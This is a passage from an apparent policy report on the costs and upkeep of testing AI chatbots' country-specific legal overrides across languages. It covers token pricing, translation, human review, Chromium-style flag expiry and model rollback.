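At published prices, the computing is fairly cheap. Tokens, the pieces of text that companies charge for, average about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 and $50. Suppose each test uses 500 tokens of input and 500 of output:

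| Test | Answers | Cost with Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited topics at a tenth | 96,985 | About $2,300 |
| Everything in full | 251,020 | About $6,000 |
| Everything in full, with 3,000 tokens of output for reasoning and answer | 251,020 | About $31,000 |
| Fine-tune, with reasoning on and off | 502,040 | About $37,000 |

GPT-6 Astra would cost about a quarter more, though its price halves if the company can wait for the answers. A cheaper model can do the judging. For work that can wait, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, so judging 251,020 answers might cost about $500. A lab running its own model would presumably pay less than these customer prices.

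Testing inherited topics at a tenth of the size therefore saves less than $4,000 per release when the answers are short. For a large lab, that is hardly worth the risk of missing a fault. The saving matters more if the answers are long or people have to read them, or if the lab releases updates every week.

Writing the questions costs much more. The base version's 20 cells need 22,820 prompts, four-fifths of them translations. That is about three times as many as the safety institutes translated together. Machine translation helps, but native speakers had to correct the Cantonese heavily because the software kept producing Mandarin. The company also has to replace questions regularly, since a model may score well on old ones because they were in its training data.

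People also have to read some of the answers. Reading 100 from each of the 50 overridden cells, at two minutes each, would take about 167 hours and cost more than $8,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. The work is also hard to divide among reviewers. MapWatch could pay almost anyone to check whether a border had moved, but someone checking an Arabic answer about Italian election law has to read Arabic and know the law. In the joint exercise, one person reviewed all the Farsi answers.

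The company could spend less on testing in languages that few of its customers use. The Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers, from full testing to a minimum level of safety. It makes an exception for attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because an attacker can choose any language, including one with few ordinary users.

No AI company appears to have published what it spends on local reviewers or legal checks. The legal work continues even when the model doesn't change. If Italy shortened its polling ban from 15 days to 10, somebody would have to notice and update both the override and the test's expected answers on the same day. Otherwise the test would mark a correct answer as an error.

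### Owners, expiry dates and rollback

Google's Chromium project has a good system for tracking exceptions. Its browser has a page of experimental settings, called flags, and the project requires each flag to have at least one listed owner, whom it notifies when the flag expires. It recommends listing the one or two engineers who know why the flag exists and a team mailing list, so that a message isn't lost when somebody leaves.

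Each Chromium flag expires with a particular version of the browser. A flag due to expire in version 105 is off by default in versions 106 and 107, though people can still restore it, and is gone in version 108. A team that wants a permanent flag must write down the reason and get approval, because every flag creates continuing work for engineers, testers and support staff.

An AI company could likewise give each regional override an owner and an expiry date, but most overrides should not switch off automatically when they expire. A polling ban would still be in force, and the company would repeat the failure of Microsoft's browser choice screen. When an override reaches its expiry date, a local lawyer should have to confirm whether the law still applies, and the next release should wait for the answer. Automatic removal makes sense only when the legal requirement has a known end, such as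 a court order that lasts six months.

The owner also needs a way to undo a bad change quickly. Restoring last week's prompt or filter takes minutes. Undoing a fine-tune means returning to older weights, which loses later improvements and can also make the chatbot apply an outdated law again. Suppose the company trains Italy's new 10-day rule into its October model, finds a serious fault, and returns to the September model. The chatbot will go back to applying the 15-day rule. If the company stores its overrides outside the model and versions them separately, it can use October's rules with September's weights. It should test that combination in advance, because nobody has run the old model with the new rules. Testing the 50 overridden cells would add 57,050 answers per release and cost about $1,400 at the prices above.
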